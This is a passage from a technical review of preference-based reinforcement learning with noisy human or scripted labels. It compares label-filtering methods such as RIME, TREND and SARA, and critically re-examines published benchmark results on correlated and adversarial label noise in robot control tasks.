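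TREND also uses expert demonstrations, one for Button-Press, two for Drawer-Open and three for Hammer. The policy first learns to imitate them, which replaces PEBBLE's exploration phase, and then continues to train on them alongside its own experience. The demonstrations give the agent information that label noise doesn't affect.

Huang and colleagues flipped 20%, 30% or 40% of a scripted teacher's labels at random and ran each condition five times. At 40% noise, TREND succeeded in more than 80% of attempts in all three tasks. PEBBLE and RIME did worse, even with the same demonstrations. On Button-Press at this noise level, PEBBLE failed completely, while the three-model selection alone succeeded in about 40% of attempts, and in about 90% with one demonstration added. PEBBLE with the demonstration avoided total failure but stayed well below 90%.

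Huang and colleagues also found that about 80% of the labels TREND selected on Hammer at 40% noise were correct. Of every 100 labels, TREND therefore kept about 48 correct and 12 wrong ones, and threw away 12 correct and 28 wrong ones. When each model selected labels for itself, success was lower but still above PEBBLE's, so exchanging labels between models improves on small-loss selection alone.

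The selection rate of 60% equals the share of correct labels at 40% noise. At 20% noise, 80 of every 100 labels are correct but the same rate keeps only 60, so it discards at least a quarter of the correct labels. Performance on Hammer fell when the rate was too high or too low, and Huang and colleagues recommend setting it near the estimated share of correct labels, which is hard to estimate for a human teacher.

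One test of TREND used real rather than simulated label noise. Gemini-1.5-Flash, a vision-language model from 2024, mislabelled 36.4% of pairs in Drawer-Open. With these labels, TREND reached about 90% success, while Wang and colleagues' unfiltered method reached about 20%, or 40% with a demonstration. On Hammer and Button-Press, the model's error rate reached as much as 50%, and all the methods struggled. The Drawer-Open result suggests that small-loss selection can work on a real model's errors, although the demonstration also contributed.

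### Learning from sets instead of pairs

*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) does not use the Bradley–Terry model. Its method, SARA, puts the winning segments from all the labelled pairs in one set and the losing segments in another, without recording which segment beat which.

SARA uses one neural network to turn each segment into a list of numbers and a second to summarise a group of segments as a single list. At each pass through the data, it randomly splits the winning segments into two halves and does the same with the losing segments. Training makes the summaries of the two winning halves more similar to each other and less similar to those of the losing halves. Because the halves change every time, the networks must learn what most winners share. The reward at each step is the cosine similarity between the list for the agent's recent behaviour and the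 summary of all the winners, which is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

A wrong label puts one poor segment among the winners and one good segment among the losers. In a set of several hundred, neither changes the summary much. However, SARA loses information about how good a winner is, because a mediocre segment that beat a terrible one counts as a winner just like an excellent segment that beat a good one.

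Rajaram and colleagues tested SARA offline, where the agent learns only from a fixed store of recorded behaviour. They used 100 to 500 labelled pairs per data set. The labels came from people, so they already contained an unknown number of errors, and the researchers flipped another 10%, 20% or 40% at random. They ran each condition eight times. The table gives the average score over six data sets, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level.

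| Extra labels flipped | Preference Transformer | Preference Transformer with ADT | DPPO | SARA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 76.8 | 75.4 | 69.5 | 77.8 |
| 10% | 77.0 | 73.5 | 68.2 | 78.0 |
| 20% | 67.0 | 71.3 | 55.3 | 77.7 |
| 40% | 61.2 | 64.4 | 51.7 | 70.7 |

Preference Transformer fits a Bradley–Terry reward model to all the labels. DPPO trains the policy directly from predicted preferences, without a reward model. SARA's performance hardly changes with up to 20% extra noise, whereas Preference Transformer's drops by about 10 points between 10% and 20%.

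The first two columns also show that ADT raised the average only at the higher noise levels. It lowered the average by 1.4 points with no added errors and by 3.5 points at 10%, but raised it by 4.3 points at 20% and 3.2 at 40%. Its cap was 30% throughout, so at low noise it was mostly discarding good labels. Results varied widely between runs, and the small losses at low noise could be due to chance.

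SARA lost to Preference Transformer in 8 of the 24 combinations of data set and noise rate, and it came last on one kitchen data set with 40% of labels flipped. Rajaram and colleagues report that SARA's advantage over each rival across the 24 combinations is statistically significant. However, their test treats the combinations as independent even though every data set appears four times, so the reported p-values overstate the evidence.

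### Methods from 2026

Filters usually treat each label separately. When several people label pairs, a method can also use who gave each label. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, added a trust value $\alpha_k$ for each teacher $k$ to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P_k(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_k d}},$$

where $d$ is the difference in summed learned reward. The trust values and the reward model train together. A positive value means that the teacher's labels agree with the learned reward, a value near zero makes the model ignore them, and a negative value reverses them. A teacher who consistently picks the worse segment then becomes as useful as a good one.

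Reversing the sign of the reward and of every trust value leaves all the formula's predictions unchanged, so the labels alone can't determine which version is right. Hosseini and colleagues start the reward at zero and give all teachers equal trust, so the majority of teachers determines the sign. In simulation, the method found the correct sign in all 200 trials with three reliable teachers and one adversary, but never with one reliable teacher and three adversaries.

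They then tested the method with PEBBLE on four robot tasks, with at most one unreliable teacher in four in the main comparisons. That teacher either guessed or tended to prefer the worse segment. The method outperformed PEBBLE, RIME and MCP, which blends labelled pairs into new ones to soften the effect of errors. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) points out that such blending can spread wrong labels. RIME and MCP don't use information about who gave each label, so this was a harder test for them. A single trust value also can't describe a teacher who is reliable on most pairs but wrong on one particular kind.

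In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) started from the idea that labels may conflict because people value different things. Their reward model has four parts that can each learn a different standard, and a router that weights the parts for each segment. They trained it offline on crowdworkers' labels for simulated walking and running, and then flipped a further 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels at random. Their model lost about 3.4 points for each extra 10% flipped, while PrefMMT, the same network with only one part, lost about 6.8.

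They also adapted RIME's filter to this offline setting, which tests it independently. The adapted version lost only 2.5 points for each additional 10% of labels flipped. With no added flips, it scored about 10 points below PrefMMT, but it overtook PrefMMT at 20% and led by 59.8 to 57.0 at 30%. However, PrefMMT processes whole sequences while the RIME version scores each step separately, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the filter from that of the network.

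A fairer comparison is with a plain reward model that also scores single steps but has no filter. On the crowd labels without added flips, the filtered version averaged 67.3 and the plain one 60.7, and about 70% of that gain came from the two Hopper data sets. In the results Yuan, Wang and colleagues report, the filtered version scored slightly higher on two of the three data sets with expert behaviour and 10 points higher on the third. These results don't support their statement that the filter lowered performance on most of these data sets because it removed informative labels on close pairs.

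Yuan, Wang and colleagues' explanation fits the Meta-World results better. The filter lowered success in three of the five Meta-World tasks, and average success was nearly the same with it (62.5%) as without it (62.7%). The researchers suggest that these labels were mostly consistent and that the filter discarded pairs that were hard to judge rather than mislabeled, but they did not measure which labels it dropped.

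The 50% limit applies to every method. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) introduces an offline method, FB-PbRL, and tests it on four Quadruped tasks with random flips. As the noise rate approached 50%, every preference-based method performed worse, and FB-PbRL's lead over DPPO shrank. The same paper reports that people's labels on two data sets of robot-hand movements contradicted the simulator's reward in 60% and 55% of cases. Random flips of otherwise correct labels at those rates would make the wrong label more likely than the right one for every comparison, so a filter that favors the majority label would keep the wrong labels.

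## Are correlated errors harder to filter than random ones?

RIME performs well under uniform noise when labels are plentiful. Li and colleagues tested it with correlated errors at noise rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, with five runs per condition, and compared its returns with those under uniform noise at the same rate.

Li and colleagues call a noise type "harder to detect" than uniform noise if RIME's agent earns a lower return under it. But the return depends both on how many errors the filter misses and on how much each missed error harms the agent. Suppose that in one run the filter misses all 100 wrong labels, but they are on pairs of nearly equal quality, so the agent loses almost nothing. In another run it catches 80 of 100 errors, but the 20 it misses teach the agent to avoid the ball. The agent does worse in the second run, even though the filter caught more errors. Li and colleagues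 don't report what share of the wrong labels RIME dropped, so their returns are only indirect evidence about the filter.

### Returns in DeepMind Control

Each cell lists RIME's mean return at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% noise. The last column averages all 12 returns in the row.

| Noise type | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 848 / 633 / 363 / 120 | 652 / 555 / 473 / 309 | 575 / 328 / 313 / 102 | 439 |
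| Magnitude | 905 / 723 / 625 / 271 | 642 / 594 / 440 / 114 | 568 / 419 / 216 / 107 | 469 |
| Similarity, embedding distance | 884 / 814 / 663 / 94 | 601 / 532 / 369 / 212 | 402 / 317 / 230 / 130 | 437 |
| Similarity, raw distance | 777 / 658 / 517 / 360 | 585 / 568 / 381 / 270 | 443 / 278 / 214 / 89 | 428 |
| Adversarial | 898 / 822 / 550 / 217 | 565 / 531 / 408 / 26 | 508 / 432 / 85 / 79 | 427 |
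| Hybrid of embedding distance and margin | 829 / 639 / 267 / 84 | 569 / 410 / 433 / 251 | 523 / 371 / 150 / 120 | 387 |
| Margin | 918 / 674 / 498 / 113 | 550 / 455 / 182 / 2 | 460 / 340 / 195 / 120 | 376 |
| Hybrid of magnitude and margin | 728 / 560 / 338 / 90 | 522 / 497 / 403 / 79 | 478 / 312 / 130 / 58 | 350 |
| Hybrid of raw distance and margin | 762 / 660 / 369 / 170 | 562 / 508 / 295 / 0 | 326 / 231 / 156 / 91 | 344 |

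Comparing eight correlated or adversarial error types with uniform noise on three tasks gives 24 comparisons at each noise rate. The correlated or adversarial errors gave a lower mean return in 83% of them at 10% noise, 46% at 20%, 75% at 30% and 67% at 40%. The task matters more than the noise rate. Returns were lower than under uniform noise in 30 of 32 comparisons on Cheetah and 24 on Quadruped, but only 11 on Walker.

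The average returns separate the noise types more clearly than the counts do. The four types that use the learned margin average between 344 and 387, 52 to 95 points below uniform noise. The other four are within 30 points of uniform noise. So on average in these tasks, tying errors to torque or clip similarity made little difference, while tying them to the reward model's uncertainty lowered the return substantially. The most extreme case is Cheetah at 40% noise, where the return falls from 309 under uniform noise to 2 under margin noise and 0.04 under the hybrid of raw distance and margin.

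Li and colleagues say that one of the hybrids gives the lowest return about 70% of the time, but their table shows this in 10 of 12 cases. For the magnitude hybrid, they tried several values of the weight $\alpha$ for each task and noise rate and reported the "optimum" one, which apparently means the most damaging. This exaggerates the magnitude hybrid's effect relative to the others, so its record of 12 lower returns out of 12 deserves less weight than the other hybrids' 9 out of 12.

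They also describe similarity noise as harder when the distance comes from the embedding than from the raw clips. The returns don't support this, since each version falls below uniform noise in 8 of 12 cases and the average returns are 437 and 428.

Walker may look like an exception partly because its baseline is low. With the same 1,000 labels and uniform noise, Cheng and colleagues reported Walker returns of 894 at 20% noise and 741 at 30%, while Li and colleagues got 633 and 363. Measured against the older figures, all eight noise types would be worse than uniform noise at both rates. But something in the setup may differ between the papers, and whatever lowered the uniform runs could have lowered the correlated ones too. (On Quadruped at 30% noise, the two papers agree closely, with 301 and 313.)

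### Returns in Meta-World

On the robot-arm tasks, Li and colleagues tested RIME with only five correlated or adversarial types.

| Noise type | Sweep-Into | Hammer | Button-Press | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 3,467 / 1,331 / 1,718 / 220 | 4,058 / 2,616 / 2,391 / 972 | 3,806 / 3,395 / 2,782 / 1,238 | 2,333 |
| Magnitude | 2,388 / 2,722 / 3,897 / 1,792 | 3,369 / 2,798 / 1,477 / 2,755 | 3,599 / 3,424 / 3,477 / 2,907 | 2,884 |
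| Hybrid of raw distance and margin | 2,430 / 2,325 / 385 / 170 | 1,748 / 954 / 821 / 754 | 3,232 / 3,053 / 1,124 / 362 | 1,446 |
| Margin | 2,399 / 444 / 1,618 / 37 | 2,568 / 1,212 / 860 / 451 | 3,215 / 2,781 / 865 / 68 | 1,377 |
| Similarity, raw distance | 1,587 / 2,093 / 197 / 404 | 1,378 / 1,066 / 851 / 732 | 3,257 / 2,492 / 1,306 / 548 | 1,326 |
| Adversarial | 1,416 / 346 / 87 / 40 | 2,231 / 869 / 814 / 444 | 3,069 / 2,196 / 714 / 398 | 1,052 |

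The returns are lower than under uniform noise in all 15 comparisons at 10% noise, 10 at 20%, 13 at 30% and 11 at 40%. Li and colleagues' summary matches these counts except at 20%, where it gives 8. It lists three noise types as worse than uniform noise on both Hammer and Button-Press, but four are worse on each: similarity, margin, adversarial and the hybrid. Correcting this raises the share at 20% noise from 53% to 67%, which makes the case against RIME slightly stronger than they claimed.

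Magnitude noise accounts for most of the exceptions. Without it, 45 of the 48 comparisons favour uniform noise. On Button-Press at 40%, magnitude noise raises the return from 1,238 to 2,907.

Similarity noise is about as harmful as uniform noise in DeepMind Control and about as harmful as margin noise in Meta-World. Raw distance may be a poor guide to similarity in robot-arm tasks because it adds up differences in all 43 observation and control values at every step. Positions on a table differ by a fraction of a metre, but each control value can differ by up to 2. Two clips with similar arm commands could therefore count as close even if the arm hit the nail in one and missed it in the other.

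At least one kind of correlated error barely affected RIME's scores. Cheng and colleagues tested it with the myopic teacher, which bases its preferences mostly on the end of a clip. RIME scored 952 on Walker and 688 on Quadruped, compared with 959 and 678 for an error-free teacher. They don't report how often the myopic teacher was wrong. Its errors may have been rare, because a robot that moves steadily does much the same at the end of a clip as at the start.

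### How errors on near-ties get past the filter

If the reward model scores two segments equally, either label has a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. This is below a threshold of 2.35, so RIME keeps the label whether it is right or wrong.

More generally, suppose the reward model ranks a pair correctly with a learned margin of $m$. A wrong label then has a loss of $\ln(1+e^m)$, so it escapes a threshold of $\tau$ if

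$$m < \ln\left(e^{\tau}-1\right).$$

At a threshold of 2.35, wrong labels pass the filter on every pair with a learned margin below 2.25. Over a 50-step segment, that margin is an average difference of only 0.045 per step in learned reward. At the stricter thresholds that RIME reached under 30% uniform noise, this margin limit drops from 2.25 to 0.50 on Walker and 0.04 on Button-Press.

With a limit of 0.04, hardly any errors get through the filter on pairs that the model ranks correctly. But the model ranks many near-ties incorrectly. A wrong label on one of these pairs agrees with the model's prediction, so its loss is below 0.69 and it passes even the strictest of these thresholds. A strict filter therefore still keeps the errors that match the reward model's mistakes, although it removes those that contradict the model.

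The ten invented Cheetah pairs used earlier to compare the noise types show how much this depends on which labels the teacher gets wrong. Each rule flipped two labels. A negative learned margin means the reward model ranks the pair incorrectly.

| Noise type | Learned margins of the flipped pairs | Losses on the wrong labels | Caught at 2.35 | Caught at 0.97 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Magnitude | 2.6 and 4.0 | 2.67 and 4.02 | Both | Both |
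| Similarity, embedding distance | 1.6 and 1.5 | 1.78 and 1.70 | Neither | Both |
| Similarity, raw distance | 1.6 and 0.3 | 1.78 and 0.85 | Neither | One |
| Hybrid of embedding distance and margin | 0.3 and 1.5 | 0.85 and 1.70 | Neither | One |
| Margin | 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.85 and 0.80 | Neither | Neither |
| Hybrid of raw distance and margin | 0.3 and −0.7 | 0.85 and 0.40 | Neither | Neither |
| Hybrid of magnitude and margin | 0.2 and −0.7 | 0.80 and 0.40 | Neither | Neither |
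| Adversarial | −2.0 and −0.7 | 0.13 and 0.40 | Neither | Neither |

With uniform noise, the filter would catch an average of 0.6 of the two errors at a threshold of 2.35, and 1.2 at a threshold of 0.97. At the lower threshold, it would also reject the correct labels on the two pairs that the reward model ranks incorrectly.

Apart from adversarial noise, the order in this table roughly matches the order of average returns in DeepMind Control. The pairs are invented, so this only illustrates how the filter's rule could produce such a pattern.

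### Why would missed near-ties matter?

A label error on a pair with a small true margin should hurt the agent's learning only slightly. Li and colleagues use this to explain why RIME still learns fairly well on Walker and Cheetah when the errors fall on similar clips.

Cheng and colleagues' results with the equal teacher support it. This teacher answers "equally good" when the true margin is less than a tenth of what the current agent earns, on average, over a segment of that length. RIME scored 955 on Walker with this teacher and 959 with one who always picked the better segment. On Hammer it succeeded in 54% of attempts rather than 56%, and on Quadruped it did better with the equal teacher, at 784 compared with 678. So RIME can do without the information in true near-ties. (The equal teacher withholds that information but never reverses it, so this is a gentler test than similarity noise.)

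Margin noise uses the learned margin, which may explain why it does more damage. Early in training, the learned margin can be close to zero when the true margin is large. Disagreement sampling, which Cheng and colleagues used in all their experiments, favours such pairs because it picks those on which the three reward models disagree. Their learned margins can average zero even when one segment is clearly better. Margin noise would then reverse many of the labels that are most useful for training the reward model.

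Nobody has tested this explanation. Testing it directly would require recording the true margins of the flipped pairs at every labelling session, and Li and colleagues don't report them. Early errors also may not do lasting harm, because RIME keeps all its labels and screens them again at each update. As the reward model improves, an early error on a pair with a large true margin should have a large loss and fail the filter.

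Margin noise could also do harm with a fully mature reward model, because as the noise rate rises, the flipped pairs are no longer all near-ties. Suppose a Cheetah's clips are spread evenly over speeds from 0 to 4 metres per second, the teacher compares every pair equally often, and the learned reward ranks them all correctly. Margin noise would then have to reverse every pair that differs by up to 0.2 metres per second to reach a noise rate of 10%, and every pair that differs by up to 0.9 metres per second to reach 40%.

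If a reward model fits all these labels, it ranks the clips by their number of wins. A clip in the middle of the speed range wrongly loses to slightly slower clips and wrongly beats slightly faster ones, so the errors cancel out. The fastest clips have few or no faster ones to beat, so their wrong losses aren't offset. At 40% noise, all the clips between 3.1 and 4 metres per second have the same number of wins, so the agent has no reason to run faster than 3.1 metres per second. Under uniform noise at the same rate, the number of wins keeps rising with speed.

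Neither explanation fully accounts for the results on Cheetah. Both should also apply to an algorithm without a filter, such as PEBBLE. But at 40% noise, switching from uniform to margin noise lowered PEBBLE's return only from 234 to 188, while it lowered RIME's from 309 to 2. If RIME's filter had merely missed every error, RIME should have done about as well as PEBBLE, so the filter probably made things worse.

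### Where most labels in a region are wrong

A filter can do this if errors outnumber correct labels among pairs of a certain kind, such as those in which one clip shows the ball in the goal. Suppose the reward model has trained on 100 similar pairs and its predicted probabilities match the share of each label. The table shows which labels RIME would keep.

| Wrong labels among similar pairs | Loss on a correct label | Loss on a wrong label | Kept at 2.35 | Kept at 0.97 | Kept at 0.71 |
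| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.11 | 2.30 | All | Correct only | Correct only |
| 40% | 0.51 | 0.92 | All | All | Correct only |
| 60% | 0.92 | 0.51 | All | All | Wrong only |
| 90% | 2.30 | 0.11 | All | Wrong only | Wrong only |

At a threshold of 2.35, the filter does nothing in any of these cases. At 0.71, it works like a majority vote, which helps when 40% of the labels are wrong but does serious harm when 60% are. If 60 of a region's 100 labels are wrong, the filter drops the 40 correct ones, and the reward model trains only on the wrong ones. The model grows more confident in the wrong answer until its loss on the correct labels passes 6.9. RIME then flips those labels, so all 100 are wrong.

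Without a filter, the reward model would also have scored the wrong segment higher, but only by a learned margin of 0.41. The 40 correct labels would have stayed in the training data, and correct labels on related pairs might have restored the right order.

Uniform noise below 50% rarely creates such a region, except by chance when there are few labels. Many of Li and colleagues' rules create one by design, because they flip every label in the selected group. Cheng and colleagues knew that small-loss selection tends to accumulate its own mistakes, which is one reason they gave RIME its warm start. But learning to predict unfamiliarity can't help the filter distinguish the better of two skilled behaviours. Ghosh and colleagues suspected the same kind of amplification with labels from the image-scoring model LIV.

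These filters come from image classification, where correlated errors are called instance-dependent label noise. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a statistical test showing that labelling errors in Clothing1M, a widely used set of real images with imperfect labels, depend on the image. According to the survey, methods that select trustworthy labels generally still work under such errors because they don't assume that errors are random, but they can perform considerably worse than under uniform noise because correct and incorrect labels are harder to tell apart. *Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) is more critical, noting that the work on small-loss selection had dealt only with errors that don't depend on the features, and that the cross-entropy loss these methods train with can't guarantee that a network won't overfit to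 wrong labels.

A filter can also do harm where wrong labels are common but not a majority. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) shows this with data in which some regions are clean and others very noisy, as when blurry photographs are mislabelled more often than sharp ones. At each pass, a network trained on the examples with the smallest losses. After 10 passes, the half of the data with the smallest losses came mainly from the clean regions. Labels in the noisy regions had larger losses, so the network ended up training less on those regions, including on their correct labels.

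A robot's reward model would then learn mostly from behaviour that is easy to judge. If a teacher often overlooks the ball near the goal, the filter may discard much of the labels' information about scoring.

### Errors tied to a visible feature

Magnitude noise should also create a region of wrong labels, yet RIME often did better under it than under uniform noise. Li and colleagues suggest that RIME can easily detect that all the pairs with large torque values are mislabelled, and that more errors make this pattern easier to detect.

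RIME does not check torque or look for such a pattern, and repeating the same kind of error would normally make it easier for the reward model to learn. A likelier explanation is that the errors fall on pairs the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin, as in the invented pairs with learned margins of 2.6 and 4.0. The model has learned the right ranking from labels on other pairs, so the wrong labels have large losses and the filter rejects them.

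PEBBLE's results support the idea that the filter is responsible. On Button-Press at 40% noise, PEBBLE got almost the same return under magnitude noise (252) as under uniform noise (237), while RIME's return more than doubled. This also argues against the simpler explanation that the true noise rate was much lower than the stated one. Li and colleagues capped the number of magnitude flips per batch, which might have lowered the rate, but a large drop should have helped PEBBLE as well.

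On Cheetah at 40% noise, magnitude noise had the opposite effect and cut RIME's return from 309 to 114. A fast runner probably needs more torque than a slow one, so the pairs with the largest difference in torque often have a large difference in speed. If torque tracked speed exactly and the clips were again spread evenly over a range of speeds, a reward model that fitted all the labels would begin to rank slower clips above faster ones once the noise rate passed 25%, half the limit for uniform noise. The real relationship between torque and speed is looser, which may be why the return hardly differed from that under uniform noise at 10% to 30% and dropped sharply only at 40%.

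Errors on pairs where one segment is clearly better are easy to catch as long as the model learns the right answer from enough correct labels on other pairs. If there are too many errors, the model learns the wrong answer from them, and the filter starts to keep the labels that match it and remove the correct ones.

### An adversary that failed on Walker

Li and colleagues built the adversarial noise to exploit RIME's filter, so it should have been the worst case. In Meta-World, RIME's return was lower with adversarial noise than with uniform noise in all 12 comparisons, and it was the lowest of any noise type in 9 of them. Adversarial noise also lowered the return on Cheetah at every noise rate. On Walker, however, RIME's return was 50 to 190 points higher with adversarial noise than with uniform noise at all four rates.

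The adversary flips the labels that will have the smallest loss once flipped. Suppose the reward model ranks 90 of 100 pairs correctly and the noise rate is 10%. The adversary can flip the labels of the 10 pairs that the model ranks incorrectly. All 100 labels then agree with the model's ranking, so none corrects its mistakes.

If the model instead ranks 98 pairs correctly, the adversary can flip only two labels to match the model's mistakes. It has to use its other eight flips on correctly ranked pairs, where the wrong labels with the smallest losses are on the pairs with the smallest learned margins. Adversarial noise then becomes mostly margin noise, which affects pairs that a good reward model correctly scores as close. Li and colleagues found that adversarial and margin noise had similar effects relative to uniform noise, with a correlation of 0.57. On Walker, margin noise also gave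 higher returns than uniform noise at noise levels of 10%, 20% and 30%.

The adversary may therefore have failed on Walker because the reward model learned early to rank the clips well, though Li and colleagues don't report its ranking accuracy. The longer warm start could have contributed, since it lasted 9,000 steps on Walker and only 2,000 on Cheetah. But it also lasted 9,000 steps on Quadruped and the three robot-arm tasks, where adversarial noise usually did serious damage.

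The adversary's goal was also narrower than its name suggests, because it chose the errors that RIME was least likely to detect without accounting for how much they would harm the agent's performance.

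## How much can these benchmark results show?

Li and colleagues ran each condition five times. They base many of their conclusions, including which noise types are harder to detect than uniform noise, on which of two average returns is higher. With five runs, one average can easily be higher by luck.

### Two gaps of very different strength

On Walker at 20% noise, RIME's return was 560 ± 33 under the magnitude hybrid and 633 ± 153 under uniform noise. On Cheetah at 40%, it was 2 ± 5 under margin noise and 309 ± 102 under uniform noise. The figure after each ± is the standard deviation, which measures how much single runs vary. The uncertainty in the gap between two averages is its standard error. With five runs on each side and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, this is

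$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{5}}.$$

The drop in return from uniform noise to the hybrid is 73 on Walker, with a standard error of 70, and 306 on Cheetah, with a standard error of 46. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from −115 to 261 on Walker and from 180 to 433 on Cheetah. The Walker runs therefore can't show whether the hybrid is worse or better than uniform noise. Detecting a true drop of 73 on Walker four times out of five would take about 36 runs of each type. But counting the tasks where the hybrid has a lower average gives Walker and Cheetah equal weight.

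The table applies the same formula to all 156 of Li and colleagues' comparisons between uniform noise and another noise type.

| Task | Comparisons | Lower return than under uniform noise | Lower by more than 2 standard errors | Higher by more than 2 standard errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker | 32 | 11 | 0 | 5 |
| Cheetah | 32 | 30 | 7 | 0 |
| Quadruped | 32 | 24 | 2 | 0 |
| Sweep-Into | 20 | 14 | 4 | 3 |
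| Hammer | 20 | 18 | 10 | 1 |
| Button-Press | 20 | 17 | 14 | 2 |

Even if the noise type made no difference, about 8% to 12% of gaps would exceed two standard errors, because five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. In DeepMind Control, that would be 8 to 11 of the 96 comparisons, and the actual number is 14. Five of those 14 come from Cheetah at 40% noise and are too large to attribute to chance. In Meta-World, chance would produce 5 to 7 large gaps in 60 comparisons, and there are 34. All six that go the "wrong" way involve magnitude noise.

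The evidence that correlated errors hurt RIME is much stronger in Meta-World than in DeepMind Control. The simple counts, 68% of comparisons in DeepMind Control and 82% in Meta-World, understate this difference. In DeepMind Control at 10% noise, Li and colleagues' count was 83%, but none of the 24 gaps reaches two standard errors.

### What pairing and pooling would add

The comparisons also aren't independent, because all the noise types for a given task and rate are compared with the same five uniform runs. On Quadruped at 10% noise, all eight types scored below the uniform average of 575, which has a standard error of 121. If that average had been one standard error lower, at 454, only three of the eight would have scored below it. A test that treated the eight results as separate evidence would greatly overstate the strength of the evidence.

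Averaging over the three DeepMind Control tasks and four noise rates reduces the standard error of each noise type's gap in return from uniform noise to about 25 points. The four noise types that use the learned margin have returns between 2.0 and 3.8 standard errors below those under uniform noise, while the other four are within about 1.2. This gives reasonable support for a link between the learned margin and lower returns, although few of the individual comparisons do. Pooled results should accompany the results for each task, because pooling can hide a real disagreement, such as the one between Walker and Cheetah.

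Pairing runs by random seed can also reduce uncertainty. The seed fixes the initial network weights and the program's random choices. A run under uniform noise and a run under margin noise that share a seed can have identical exploration phases, since no labels arrive until exploration ends. Subtracting one return from the other then removes some of the random variation they share. With a standard deviation of 150 on both sides and a correlation of 0.5 between paired runs, the standard error falls from 95 to 67. The benefit may be smaller in practice, because small differences early in training can make the two runs diverge. Li and colleagues report only averages and standard deviations, so readers can't calculate the paired standard error from their tables.

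Averages can also describe a task poorly when runs either succeed or fail. On Sweep-Into at 30% uniform noise, the return was 1,718 ± 2,078. Two runs near 4,000 and three near 200 would give these figures. In that case, one more success would raise the average by about 760, so a list of the five returns would be more informative than any interval.

*PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) used ten seeds and reported an interval of two standard errors on either side of each average. Doubling the number of runs reduces the standard error by only about 30%, but intervals at least show which gaps between averages are small compared with the uncertainty.

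### Choosing the hybrid's weight

The magnitude hybrid was apparently reported at its most damaging weight, which introduces a bias that more runs would not remove. As the noise rate goes up, the chosen weight on the torque difference rises from 0.5 to 0.9 on Walker but falls from 0.9 to 0.1 on Cheetah and from 0.9 to 0.3 on Quadruped. These opposite trends could be real, but picking the lowest of several noisy averages could also produce them.

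Suppose Li and colleagues tried five weights, ran each one five times, and all the weights were equally harmful. The lowest of the five averages would fall about 1.16 standard errors below the true value. With the magnitude hybrid's average standard deviation of 99, that is 52 points, more than half of the 90 points by which it scored below uniform noise. Evaluating the chosen weight only on new seeds would remove this bias.

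PEBBLE's results suggest that selection of the weights doesn't fully explain the lower returns under hybrid noise. Its average return in DeepMind Control was 82 points lower under the magnitude hybrid than under uniform noise. If Li and colleagues chose the weights using RIME and reused them for PEBBLE, this is close to an independent check. The hybrid of raw distance and margin is also less exposed to selection because its weight was 0.5 throughout, and the return under it was still 95 points lower than under uniform noise.

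### Whose noise was the filter built for?

Cheng and colleagues developed RIME on uniform noise because, among the simulated teachers they considered, the one that flips labels at random had done the most damage, and they expected a solution to the hard case to carry over to easier ones. That is a sensible way to choose among those teachers, but the reasoning doesn't cover Li and colleagues' noise types.

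Li and colleagues kept RIME's settings, apart from adjustments for each task, so the comparison favored uniform noise, which the filter was designed for. A lower return under margin noise could mean that filtering by loss can't handle such errors, or that the threshold was wrong for them. To find out which, someone would have to tune the threshold for each noise type on one set of seeds and test it on another. The untuned result still matters in practice because a person using RIME with a real teacher wouldn't know which kind of noise to tune for.

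### Far more labels than people usually give

The runs used between 1,000 and 80,000 labels. The students who taught Hopper to do backflips gave only 100 labels per agent. Taranovic and colleagues collected 50 comparisons per task from each of ten people, on two Meta-World tasks. One Hammer run, with 80,000 labels, would need 1,600 people giving 50 labels each, or one person working for about 67 hours at three seconds per pair.

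The number of labels could change which type of noise does more harm. Extra labels reduce scatter but not bias, so the disadvantage of correlated errors should grow with the label budget. Li and colleagues' results fit this pattern, with the clearest gaps in Meta-World, where every run had at least 20,000 labels. But those tasks also have different robots and rewards, and no task appears with more than one budget. With 50 or 100 labels, an agent may do badly under either type of noise because it has too little to learn from.

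Taranovic and colleagues trained each of their ten agents on a different person's labels, so the spread in their results includes differences between people as well as between seeds. Training all ten agents on one person's labels would leave out the differences between people, and the resulting intervals would be too narrow for any claim about people in general.

### Return, success and the teacher's idea of "better"

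Cheng and colleagues report success rates and Li and colleagues report returns, and the two measures can rank Meta-World agents differently. For example, in a 500-step episode, an arm that hovers near the button and earns 6 per step would finish with a return of 3,000 without ever pressing it. An arm that earns 1 per step for the first half, then presses the button and earns 10 per step for the rest, would finish with 2,750.

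In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) found that their method, PPL, earned the highest return on the Door-Open task, but its success rate was 6 to 10 percentage points below that of a reward-based method on all four data sets. They concluded that the task's imprecise reward lets agents collect reward without opening the door.

Taranovic and colleagues report that methods ranked largely the same by return as by success, but this is hard to rely on because their table of returns probably contains copying errors. With 50 labels, in each of the ten tasks, the table lists the same average return for behaviour cloning, which imitates recorded behaviour, as for P-IQL, which learns from preferences. With 500 labels, both have a return of 1,281 on a peg-insertion task, although their success rates are 48% and 78%.

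Papers also differ in when they score an agent. Li and colleagues report the final return. Taranovic and colleagues smooth each learning curve and report its peak, and Cho and colleagues also report a maximum. An agent that learns a task and later loses the skill by exploiting a flawed reward model would have a high peak score but a low final return. Peak scores could therefore hide some of the harm that label errors cause.

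Scripted teachers also differ in the definition of "better" that determines their labels. Li and colleagues' teacher adds up the simulator's reward over each segment. Cho and colleagues' teacher estimates regret, or how far a segment's behaviour falls short of what the best policy would achieve. Taranovic and colleagues' teacher prefers actions an expert agent would probably take.

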